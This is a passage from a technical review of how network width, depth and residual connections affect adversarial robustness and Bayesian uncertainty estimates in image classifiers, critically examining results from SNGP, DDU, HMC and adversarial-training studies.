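| Exact posterior, prior variance scaled by 1/N | Predictions settle at those of a Gaussian process |
| Exact posterior, prior variance not scaled | The prior output variance grows in proportion to width, so there is no comparable limit |
| Mean-field inference, odd activation function | Predictions return to the prior |
| Mean-field inference, ReLU | Depends on the data; no general result |
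| MC dropout | Gaussian process before training; no proof after training |

The predictions differ because the methods store what the network has learned in different places. In a wide linear network, the exact posterior can store it in many tiny correlations between weights. Mean-field inference removes those correlations, and the penalty for replacing them grows with width. Dropout stores the information in one trained set of weights, and the spread of its predictions reflects the random masks rather than the range of weights that the data allow. If a wider tanh network gives more uncertain predictions under mean-field inference, this is probably because the predictions no longer depend on the data. The same change under HMC would need another explanation.

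## Theory of depth and residual connections

Widening a layer adds terms to a sum, while adding a layer applies another function to the output of the others. A small change to the input can therefore grow from layer to layer, which helps an attacker, or disappear along the way. Uncertainty estimates get worse when the difference between a familiar and an unfamiliar input disappears, because the network then gives both the same answer with the same confidence.

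### How changes grow through the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. It measures the worst-case sensitivity of the output, as Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, explains. If K is 5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, K is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, known as the spectral norm ‖W‖. ReLU never increases a difference, so a plain network of L layers satisfies

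K ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖

With a norm of 2 in every layer, the bound is 1,024 for ten layers and over a million for twenty.

The true constant can be far smaller than the bound, because consecutive layers may not stretch the same direction most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a norm of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, yet together they leave every vector unchanged. Five such pairs have a bound of 1,024 and a true constant of 1. Activation functions can widen the gap further, since a ReLU unit with a negative sum doesn't pass on small changes. *DREG* (2026) criticises limits on weights because they don't account for the local slopes of the activation functions.

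A deeper network with a larger bound K is also not necessarily easier to fool. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by 10 multiplies K by 10 but changes no label. The guarantee depends on K relative to the gap between the two highest outputs. The label cannot change as long as the perturbation is shorter than gap/(√2 · K). With a gap of 1 and K = 1,024, this guaranteed radius is 0.0007. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value, allows a perturbation of length 1.74, about 2,500 times as long. Beyond the guaranteed radius, an attack may or may not exist.

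### Typical growth and the starting weights

Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, calculates typical growth instead of the worst case. In a network with random weights and d units per layer, each layer multiplies the squared length of a change by d times the variance of the weights, on average. ReLU roughly halves this, because it blocks about half the units. Kent uses a variance of 1. For a general variance s², the same calculation says that L layers multiply the length of a change by about

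(d · s² / 2)^(L/2)

With 128 units and a variance of 1, changes grow eightfold per layer. Common schemes for choosing the starting weights prevent this. He initialisation sets the variance to 2/d, which makes the factor exactly 1 at any depth. LeCun initialisation sets it to 1/d, so changes shrink to 71% of their length at each layer and to 3% of their original length after ten layers.

Kent attacked convolutional networks and measured the ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input. Training greatly increased this ratio but made it depend less on depth. In networks with 32 channels and random weights, the ratio rose from 0.75 for 2 layers to 109 for 32 layers. After training on photographs of food, it rose from 579 to 3,163 over the same depths, a much smaller proportional increase. Among trained residual networks, it hardly varied between 18 and 152 layers.

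Theory that includes training also finds no single effect of depth. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study average rather than worst-case robustness. They prove that in lazy training, where the weights barely move from their starting values, extra depth improves robustness with LeCun initialisation and reduces it with He initialisation. Two experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about depth because they used different starting weights. The growth formula accounts for only the LeCun result, because it predicts shrinking changes in that case but no effect of depth with He initialisation. Width reduces robustness in networks with too few parameters to fit the training data and improves it in networks with more than enough. When training moves the weights substantially, their result on width covers only two-layer ReLU networks.

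### The two-sided bound for residual blocks

Suppose the learned part F of a residual block h(x) = x + F(x) has a Lipschitz constant a below 1, and consider two inputs at distance D. The difference between the outputs is

h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (F(x) − F(x′))

The first bracket has length D and the second has length at most aD. If they point the same way, the total is at most (1 + a)D, and if they point in opposite directions, it is at least (1 − a)D. Each further block does the same to the output of the one before, so after L blocks

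(1 − a)^L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)^L · ‖x − x′‖

where h now stands for the whole stack.

| Constant a of each block | Blocks L | Smallest scaling of a distance | Largest scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.005 | 117 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.36 | 2.69 |

The upper limit restricts how far a small perturbation can move the features, which are the numbers that reach the final layer. The lower limit guarantees that two different inputs keep different features. Both limits weaken as depth increases unless a shrinks in proportion.

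Guaranteeing the lower limit requires a constraint on the weights that keeps a below 1, because a residual connection alone does not provide it. If the learned part computes F(x) = −x, the block outputs zero for every input. A few ReLU units can compute this F exactly, since −x = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

The usual constraint is spectral normalisation. At each training step, the algorithm estimates the spectral norm of every weight matrix and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a limit c. In small fully connected networks, this reduces accuracy only slightly. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) tested seven ways of constraining the weights of a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, and spectral normalisation was one of three that came within 1% of the unconstrained baseline's accuracy.

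Spectral normalisation alone is not enough to prevent a network from merging inputs either. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the standard account, in which dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm does prevent this. But a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second also has a spectral norm of 1, and it merges inputs that differ only in the second coordinate. In a plain network, normalisation gives only the upper limit. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) acknowledges that its own normalised output layers do not enforce the lower limit across the whole network.

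The derivation also fails for real image networks at the layers that reduce the image's resolution, because the shortcut there cannot pass its input on unchanged. In a standard residual network, it often uses only one pixel in every two-by-two patch. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 also reduces 3,072 input values to 512 features, and no continuous function that does this can keep all possible inputs apart in proportion to their distance. The lower limit can hold at best for the much smaller set of natural images.

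### Feature collapse and two methods against it

Training for classification rewards a network only for separating the classes. A network that tells red squares from blue squares may keep only the colour, and then a red car has the same features as a red square, which is called feature collapse. No later layer, ordinary or Bayesian, can undo it, and neither can a separate detector applied to these features.

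Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, used the two-sided bound to address the problem. Their method, SNGP, adds spectral normalisation to a residual network and replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows with the distance between a new input's features and those of the training data. It needs one trained network and one pass per input. They tested each component separately on Wide ResNet-28-10, a residual network of depth 28, trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting unfamiliar images, where 1 is perfect:

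| Version | Calibration error, clean images | Calibration error, corrupted images | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

Each component alone improved detection but slightly worsened calibration, and only the combination improved both. This fits the idea that a distance-based output layer needs features that preserve distance. But all four versions have residual connections, so the experiment does not measure what the connections contribute.

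The networks also did not meet the conditions of the bound. Liu and colleagues set the norm limit c to 6, because smaller limits on convolutional layers hurt accuracy. With a = 6, the factor 1 − a in the lower limit is −5, so the limit rules out nothing. They suspect that the effective constraint is tighter than it looks, or at least different, because their technique does not control the true norm of a convolution precisely and other layers rescale the activations. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) explains why the control is imprecise. Common implementations normalise the kernel after flattening it into a matrix, but the true norm depends on how the convolution acts across the whole image. The theory motivated the method, but it does not guarantee that the tested networks preserve distances.

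Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, simplified the approach. They train an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fit one multivariate bell curve per class to the features of the training images. A new image whose features have low density under these curves counts as unfamiliar. They also tested VGG-16, a plain network without residual connections. These are the AUROC scores for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, averaged over 25 runs:

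| Network | Spectral normalisation | Entropy of the prediction | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | No | 0.944 | 0.961 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | Yes | 0.941 | 0.979 |
| VGG-16 | No | 0.858 | 0.893 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 0.875 | 0.896 |

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections probably matter more than spectral normalisation, since the Wide ResNet did well without normalisation and VGG-16 did worse with or without it. But the Wide ResNet also beats VGG-16 when the score is plain entropy, which does not use distances between features. Without normalisation, it leads by 0.087 with entropy and 0.068 with feature density. The two networks differ in depth, width and accuracy (96.0% against 93.6%), and any of these could explain much of the gap. The argument that shortcuts alone make a network sensitive to its input also fails when F(x) = −x, because the block's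 output, x + F(x), is then zero for every input.

Other results in the same paper support the explanation better. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, entropy detected a set of unfamiliar images no better than guessing in every case. Feature density reached an AUROC of 0.594 with ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider residual network, but only 0.517 with VGG-16, so the difference here does seem to lie in the features. Spectral normalisation also helped a residual network more than VGG-16, as the theory predicts. On house numbers, it raised the density score of the Wide ResNet by 0.018 and that of VGG-16 by 0.004, although the Wide ResNet's gain fell to about 0.004 on two other sets of unfamiliar images. The norm limit was 3, again outside the range of the bound.

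Mukhoti and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained fully connected networks with four layers of 128 units, with and without a residual connection, on a toy problem of two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Feature density was high only near the data in the residual network, but did not reflect distance from the data in the plain one. The plain network seems to have lacked spectral normalisation as well as the residual connection, and the evidence is pictures, with no score.

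More recent work suggests that residual networks remain vulnerable to collapse. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an added penalty that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. Accuracy rose, but the average AUROC for unfamiliar images fell from 0.948 to 0.937, so the shortcuts did not cancel the effect of the penalty. The drop is small, and the scores overstate how well Ray's detector would handle new kinds of input, because it had learned from some house-number images before being tested on others. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead measures density in the intermediate layers of a trained network. If only the last few layers merge two inputs, an earlier layer still distinguishes them, and the weights need no constraint.

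Even a network that preserved distance perfectly would do little to detect adversarial examples. They lie close to the original input, so their features must also lie close to the original's. With a = 0.1 and ten blocks, a perturbation of length 1 moves the features by at most 2.59. This bound makes it harder for an attack to change the label, but an attack that still succeeds produces an input that looks familiar. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, recommends giving distance from the decision boundary as much importance as distance from the data.

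### Residual networks as sums of paths

A signal can pass through each residual block or take the shortcut around it. With two blocks and linear F₁ and F₂, multiplying out gives

(1 + F₂)(1 + F₁)x = x + F₁x + F₂x + F₂F₁x

which is a sum over four paths. Ten blocks give 1,024 paths. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, extend this expansion to non-linear blocks, where derivatives of the blocks appear in the longer paths, and describe added depth as an enlargement of an implicit ensemble.

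The expansion also gives the upper limit on distances. If each linear block stretches a difference by at most a factor of a, a path through k blocks stretches it by at most aᵏ, and summing over all paths in a network of L blocks gives (1 + a)^L. For a = 0.1 and ten blocks, paths through at most two blocks contribute 2.45 of the total 2.59. Such a network behaves much like a shallow one, which may help explain why adding residual blocks does not make sensitivity explode.

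Dherin and Munn multiply the learned part F of every block by a factor λ to control the growth in the number of paths. With λ = 1/n for n blocks, they could train networks with thousands of layers and no normalisation layers. If each F has a Lipschitz constant of 1, this choice also keeps the two-sided bound useful, since its limits approach 0.37 and 2.72 as n grows. But they found that values near 1/√n gave better accuracy. For 100 blocks, that means λ = 0.1, and under the same Lipschitz assumption the limits widen to 0.00003 and 13,781, so the more accurate scaling loses nearly all of the guarantee.

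Calling the paths of a residual network an "ensemble" can mislead because, as Dherin and Munn point out, they share weights, unlike the members of a deep ensemble. The network also adds the paths into a single prediction, with no measure of how much they differ. Having more paths does not make an ordinary residual network Bayesian. The ensemble idea may still matter for MC dropout. In earlier experiments that Dherin and Munn describe, deleting a whole block from a trained residual network did little damage, while deleting a layer from a plain network ruined it. Dropping units inside a block might likewise change the prediction less than in a plain network, in which case MC dropout would give lower uncertainty estimates for reasons unrelated to the data.

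### Depth and the uncertainty between clusters

Depth also affects which kinds of uncertainty a Bayesian approximation can express. If the training inputs form two widely separated clusters, uncertainty should be low at the clusters and higher between them. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong and Burt, 2019) proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer cannot always represent this pattern under mean-field inference or MC dropout.

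With dropout on the hidden units, the variance over random masks is proportional to the average of (vⱼφ(hⱼ(x)))². Each φ(hⱼ(x))² is convex because it is zero on one side of a point and rises as a parabola on the other. The variance is therefore convex too, so between any two inputs it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those inputs. If the variance is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 anywhere between them.

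The limit for mean-field inference is slightly looser. Under certain conditions on where the points lie, the variance between two points cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those points, according to *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a doctoral thesis. In the example, it could reach 0.2 at most, however wide the gap. Foong and Burt found strong empirical evidence that exact inference on the same networks has no such limit, so the limit comes from the approximation, not the architecture. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) showed that the standard splits of several regression datasets do not adequately test for this problem, and used splits with a gap in the training data instead.

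More layers remove the restriction in principle. In a linear model with two inputs, mean-field inference makes the slopes w₁ and w₂ independent. Adding a layer changes the output to a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with a, b₁ and b₂ all independent. The slopes are then ab₁ and ab₂, which share the factor a. If a has mean 1 and variance 1, and b₁ and b₂ have mean 1 and variance 0.1, each slope has variance 1.2 and their covariance is 1, which gives a correlation of 0.83.

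In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue that deep networks do not need complicated approximations to the posterior. They prove several results indicating that a deep network with independent weights can induce a distribution over functions similar to that of a shallower network with correlated weights. Foong and Burt similarly conclude that, for deep networks, some mean-field and dropout distributions give flexible uncertainty estimates, including higher uncertainty between clusters of data.

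These results describe what some setting of the approximation can represent, but training chooses a setting by a different criterion. No data lie in the gap, so greater uncertainty there does not improve the fit, and the weights that would produce it may incur a large penalty for departing from the prior. Foong and Burt found that trained deeper networks can still show similar failures.

Experiments with three hidden layers of 100 units have given mixed results. In the doctoral thesis, mean-field inference gave clearly raised uncertainty in the gap, though less than HMC did. *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) used residual connections and a different dataset with three clusters. In that experiment, both mean-field inference and dropout produced error bars about as wide in the gaps as at the data.

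## Controlled experiments on the robustness of ordinary networks

A Bayesian network averages over functions that its architecture can compute, so an architecture that makes those functions harder to fool may also make their average harder to fool. Experiments on ordinary networks measure the architecture's effect on robustness without this averaging. Ordinary networks also take much less compute to train, and researchers have compared well over a thousand of them.

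### Residual connections at equal size

Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that were identical except that one had shortcuts. Each network had three groups of convolutional layers. A network of "depth" 4 had four two-layer units in each group, or 24 convolutional layers in all. In the residual version, a shortcut linked each unit's input to its second layer. Shortcuts add no parameters, so both networks in a pair had the same size, depth and width. They repeated the comparison at two widths and attacked every network with FGSM, a one-step attack.

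At the smaller width, the residual networks were consistently more robust than their plain counterparts, and they became more robust as they got deeper. At twice that width, the plain networks were more robust at depths 3 and 4. Cazenavette and colleagues noticed that the residual networks at these depths reached zero training loss very quickly. Their weights then stopped changing, so they missed the late phase of training in which robustness usually improved most. This explanation is doubtful because the paper's training curves, which are for a shallower network, show late gains only for versions that refine their activations over several passes, the method the paper proposes. In the ordinary single-pass version, robustness fell as training continued.

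The deeper plain networks also struggled to fit the training data. A network that misclassifies a clean image can't be robust on it, so poor training alone lowers robust accuracy. The experiment controls for size but not for how well each network trained. It also relies on FGSM, which can badly overstate robustness. The results appear only as curves, so they support the direction of the effect, with exceptions, but not an estimate of its size.

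Cazenavette and colleagues had expected shortcut connections to help on theoretical grounds. A ReLU layer can be viewed as a rough solution to sparse coding, the problem of describing the input as a sum of a few stored patterns. The description is less sensitive to noise when the patterns overlap little, and extra layers or connections lower the minimum overlap an architecture allows. But only the best possible weights reach that minimum, and training may not find them.

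### Normally trained networks under strong attack

At the usual budgets, a strong attack reduces the accuracy of networks trained without adversarial examples to nearly zero. Two architectures may both score 0% even though one requires much larger changes to fool, and this difference shows up only at smaller budgets. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, attacked a plain six-layer CIFAR-10 network with PGD. Its accuracy was 73% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, 48% at 4/255, 13% at 8/255 and 0.3% at 16/255.

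The same paper contains a result that seems to show a very large effect of architecture. Here the attack was PGD with 250 steps and a limit of 7.0 on the Euclidean length of the whole change:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 4 layers | 82.0% | 5.9% |
| Plain, 6 layers | 90.7% | 5.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.6% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 95.9% | 67.6% |
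| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 90.8% | 28.5% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks with residual connections learn smoother functions even under normal training. The size of the allowed perturbation makes this hard to believe. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation of length √3072 · ε, or about 55.4ε. A maximum length of 7.0 therefore permits any change of up to 32/255 per value, four times the usual limit. If the 46% were real, a normally trained ResNet-18 would be nearly as robust at 32/255 as adversarially trained and much larger networks are at 8/255.

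Other results in the paper suggest that the attack failed. A change of up to 16/255 per value has a length of at most 3.48. On the six-layer network, PGD with that limit per value left 0.29% accuracy. PGD with a length limit of 3.5, which permits all the same changes and more, left 14.26%, so the second attack must have missed adversarial examples that its limit allowed. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 also did worse than the normally trained one, when one would expect the reverse. And the pretrained ResNet-18 kept 67.6% accuracy against the direct attack but only 58.0% against images altered to fool its adversarially trained version, although an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who works on a different network.

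Overconfidence is a likely cause. ResNet-18 classified 99.9% of its training images correctly. When a network gives the true label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the loss and its gradient become zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if adversarial examples lie nearby. An architecture can therefore look robust because it fits its training data so well.

Real differences in depth, shortcuts or parameter count may still explain part of the gap. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, could help settle this. One of the attacks uses no gradients, and an image counts as robust only if it withstands all four. But Zou and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for the six-layer network.

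How normally trained networks rank in robustness may also depend on the dataset. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier comparison of hand-designed architectures with ones found by automated search. Without adversarial training, the architectures found by search were more robust on small datasets and simple tasks, but less robust on larger datasets or harder tasks.

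### Depth and width under adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks typically reach about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which leaves room for architectures to differ. Huang, Wang and colleagues started from WRN-34-10, a residual network with 34 layers, ten times the base width and about 46 million parameters. Its blocks form three stages, each with lower image resolution and more channels than the last. The researchers trained networks with all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage and tested them with 20-step PGD.

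Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points depending on how the blocks were distributed across stages. Some of these networks were more robust than some with over 80 million parameters. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in successive stages and about half as many parameters as WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th.

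Narrowing the last stage worked as well. Cutting its width factor from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy by 2 to 3 points and left 17 million parameters. Huang, Wang and colleagues then kept these proportions and scaled all the widths together, at constant depth:

| Relative width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
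| 1 | 17.1 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 1.5 | 38.3 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 68.1 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

Increasing the width from 0.25 to 1 added 4.1 points, and doubling it to 2 added only 0.4. The parameter count grew with the square of the width, so the early gain could come from the greater width or the additional parameters.

To explain the benefit of a small last stage, the researchers measured how far each network's outputs moved under attack, relative to the size of the change in the input. This is a practical counterpart of the Lipschitz constant. Narrowing either the last or the middle stage reduced this sensitivity, but narrowing the middle stage did not improve robustness. The narrowest network in the table had very stable outputs and the lowest robust accuracy. Low sensitivity seems to help only if the network still has enough capacity to learn the task.

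In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Huang, Lu and colleagues extended this work to more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks and three datasets. On CIFAR-10, they varied the depth of each stage in 343 networks and the width of each stage in 512. The rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.56 for depth and 0.22 for width. Ignoring ties, this means the deeper of two randomly chosen networks was more robust about 78% of the time, and the wider of two about 61% of the time. The deeper and wider networks also needed more computation, so these figures don't isolate the effect of depth or width.

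The researchers therefore fixed the amount of computation and traded depth against width. They described each network by its depth share:

depth share = blocks / (blocks + sum of the stages' width factors)

WRN-28-10, a standard network, has 12 blocks and width factors that add up to 30, so blocks make up a 0.29 share of the combined total. Robust accuracy rose until this share reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. A network with 35 blocks and width factors that add up to 15 has a share of 0.7 and needs about as much computation as WRN-28-10. The advantage of deep, narrow networks is the opposite of what the worst-case bound on sensitivity would suggest, since that bound grows exponentially with depth.

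Huang, Lu and colleagues also redesigned the residual block. In a network with 33 blocks and about 265 million parameters, four changes raised robust accuracy from 54.5% to 57.8% with almost no change in computation. Robustness was tested with a 40-step attack that targets the gap between the true label's output and the highest output for any other label. Squeezing the channels around the main convolution added 0.55 percentage points, splitting that convolution into parallel parts added 0.46, linking the parts in sequence added 1.41, and adding a module that rescales channels added 0.84. The first change also increased the number of layers per block from two to three, so the redesigned network was about 50% deeper.

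Against AutoAttack, they put the gain at about 3 points for the new block alone, 2.5 for the new scaling alone and over 3.5 for both, according to the supplementary materials to *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. Independent gains would have added up to 5.5, so the two changes partly do the same work. The combined designs compare with standard networks as follows on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

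| Computation per image | Standard network | Redesigned network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 billion operations | 51.7% (37 million parameters) | 54.4% (19 million) | 2.8 points |
| About 10 billion | 52.0% (67 million) | 55.5% (39 million) | 3.5 points |
| About 19 billion | 52.6% (128 million) | 55.8% (76 million) | 3.2 points |
| About 39 billion | 52.8% (267 million) | 56.3% (147 million) | 3.5 points |

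Making the standard network seven times as large added 1.1 points, while the smallest redesigned network beat the largest standard one.

These results carry over to larger images. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) changed the depth and width of ResNet-50 on ImageNet while keeping its size almost constant (25.7 and 25.8 million parameters). They increased the number of blocks from 16 to 27, nearly halved the widths and cut the last stage from three blocks to one. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 rose from 30.6% to 33.9%. The standard deviation over repeated runs was at most 0.15 points, so chance does not explain the gain. But the experiment cannot show which of these three changes produced it.

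Peng and colleagues then changed the network's first layers, added a channel-rescaling module and replaced ReLU with a smoother function. The smoother function alone added 3.2 points, about as much as the new depth and width. All the changes together, combined with a stronger form of adversarial training, raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 44.1%. The gains across their ImageNet networks were 4 to 9 points.

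Part of this gain comes from better classification in general, since clean accuracy also rose, from 63.9% to 70.2%. Under attack, the original ResNet-50 still correctly classified 55% of the images it had classified correctly without the attack. At that rate, the higher clean accuracy would account for about 3.4 of the 9.2 points.

These experiments do not properly test residual connections or fully connected layers. Nearly all the networks have residual connections. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained some blocks without them and plotted the results, but drew no conclusion about shortcuts. The largest gap between architectures is between two networks that Huang, Wang and colleagues trained in the same way. VGG-11, a plain network with 9.2 million parameters, reached 39.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while DenseNet-121, which has many shortcuts and 7.0 million parameters, reached 50.3%. DenseNet-121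 is also about eleven times as deep and classified 86% of clean images correctly, against 78% for VGG-11, so it is unclear how much of the gap the shortcuts explain. The experiments on width vary the number of channels in convolutional layers, and their results may not apply to fully connected ones.

### Effects of architecture and training compared

The benefit of a better architecture depends heavily on how the networks are trained. Peng and colleagues compared WRN-28-10 with their redesigned version of it, at about 37 million parameters each, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

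| Training method | Standard | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.5% | 52.0% | 3.5 points |
| TRADES | 51.8% | 52.1% | 0.3 points |
| MART | 50.3% | 50.8% | 0.5 points |
| With one million generated images | 61.7% | 65.1% | 3.5 points |

TRADES penalises differences between a network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image, and MART puts extra weight on images that the network misclassifies. With 10,000 test images, a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the gains under TRADES and MART could be due to chance. The paper summarises its CIFAR gains as 1 to 3 points, but the individual results range more widely. Huang, Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their smallest redesigned network. Under the 40-step attack, it gained 5.1 points over WRN-28-10 with standard adversarial training, 2.6 with TRADES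 and 1.5 with MART.

Changing the training had a much larger effect than changing the architecture. For the unmodified WRN-28-10, adding the generated images raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points. The robust accuracy of a larger network, WRN-70-16, rose from 50.2% with standard adversarial training to 70.7% with 50 million generated images. Redesigning that network added another 0.4 points, bringing it to 71.1%, the best result on the public leaderboard RobustBench in 2023.

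Smaller training choices can also hide or mimic an effect of architecture. Huang, Wang and colleagues compared WRN-34-12 with a reshaped network of nearly equal size, about 67 million parameters. Under AutoAttack, the reshaped network scored 0.9 points higher with standard adversarial training, 1.6 with TRADES and 0.6 with 500,000 extra images. But WRN-34-12 fell from 49.2% at its best point in training to 46.1% at the end, a drop of 3.1 points, which is more than any of these gains. Although the two networks were similar in size, the reshaped one also needed twice as much computation.

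More recently, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured robustness without a fixed budget, so they could compare normally trained networks too. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the prediction, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and continued this way for up to 50 directions. The distances were similar in two residual networks, while adversarial training increased them and made the boundaries between classes flatter. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture does. Because both networks were residual, the results don't show whether a plain network would have differed more.

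In adversarially trained ordinary networks, rearranging depth and width at equal size or computation typically changes robust accuracy by about 3 points. A full redesign can improve it by anywhere from almost nothing to 5 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method. A gap of that size between two Bayesian networks would therefore not by itself be evidence of a specifically Bayesian effect.

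## Controlled experiments on the uncertainty of Bayesian approximations

Making a network larger can raise or lower its epistemic uncertainty, depending on how one approximates the posterior. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) trained residual networks with 18 to 152 layers on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty rose with size under a form of variational inference but hardly changed under MC dropout. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, epistemic uncertainty fell with size under MC dropout. To explain such results, one needs a reference that shows whether the exact posterior changed or only the approximation.

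### Width and depth on a regression task

For small networks, HMC can in principle provide that reference. In *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, the published version of their study, Sheinkman and Wade compared HMC with mean-field inference on 500 noisy points from the curve y = x² sin(10x), with x between 0 and 2. Their networks were fully connected, with ReLU or sigmoid activations. The width test used a single hidden layer of 20, 200, 1,000 or 2,000 units, giving 61 to 6,001 weights and biases. The depth test used one to six hidden layers of 20 units, giving 61 to 2,161.

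The researchers measured the root mean squared error, which is the typical distance between prediction and correct value, and the coverage, which is the share of cases in which the model's 95% interval contains the correct value. Coverage should be 0.95, and a lower figure means that the model is overconfident. The results appear as curves without exact figures, but the directions are clear:

| Method and activation | From 20 to 2,000 units | From 1 to 6 layers |
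|---|---|---|
| HMC, ReLU | Lowest error in wide networks; intervals too narrow | Predictions get worse |
| HMC, sigmoid | Lower error than mean-field; in wide networks, worse than HMC with ReLU on both scores | Predictions do not improve |
| Mean-field, ReLU | Higher error than HMC, better coverage | Error and coverage improve |
| Mean-field, sigmoid | Error rises, and predictions revert to the prior at 1,000 units | Error and coverage improve, with an exception at 5 layers |

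HMC had a lower error than mean-field inference at every width, with both activations. Its coverage was worse in all but one case, a sigmoid network with 2,000 units and a heavy-tailed prior. But vague predictions can also have high coverage. With bell-shaped priors, even the wide sigmoid networks that no longer fit the data under mean-field inference covered the true curve more often than HMC did.

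The errors in the depth test ranged from roughly 0.06 to 0.20, while predicting zero everywhere would give about 1.3. The gains of mean-field inference agree with the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues that depth can make up for missing correlations between weights. However, Sheinkman and Wade initialized networks with one or two layers differently from deeper ones, because they found that no single scheme worked at every depth. At five layers, the error jumped for ReLU under one prior and for sigmoid under the other, which looks more like failed training than an effect of depth.

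Sheinkman and Wade also trained the networks on the middle of the input range and tested them on both ends. HMC with ReLU had the lowest error, but its intervals missed the true curve almost everywhere. With 200 ReLU units, neither method became noticeably less certain outside the training range. Wider ReLU networks under mean-field inference had the best results overall, and deeper ones were almost as accurate as HMC and had better coverage.

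The activation function can matter as much as the size of the network. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the activation function drastically altered calibration while accuracy stayed similar, and that mean-field inference was more sensitive to this choice than sampling. A slightly larger convolutional network also separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty much better than a simple fully connected one, though the two differed in both layer type and size.

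### Why HMC's intervals may be too narrow

Sheinkman and Wade suggest that HMC failed to explore a posterior with many peaks. Suppose that two equally probable peaks predict 0.5 and 1.5 at some input, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A sampler that stays at the first peak gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.7, while the correct interval is about 0.34 to 1.66. The narrow interval would then be caused by the sampler, not by the exact posterior.

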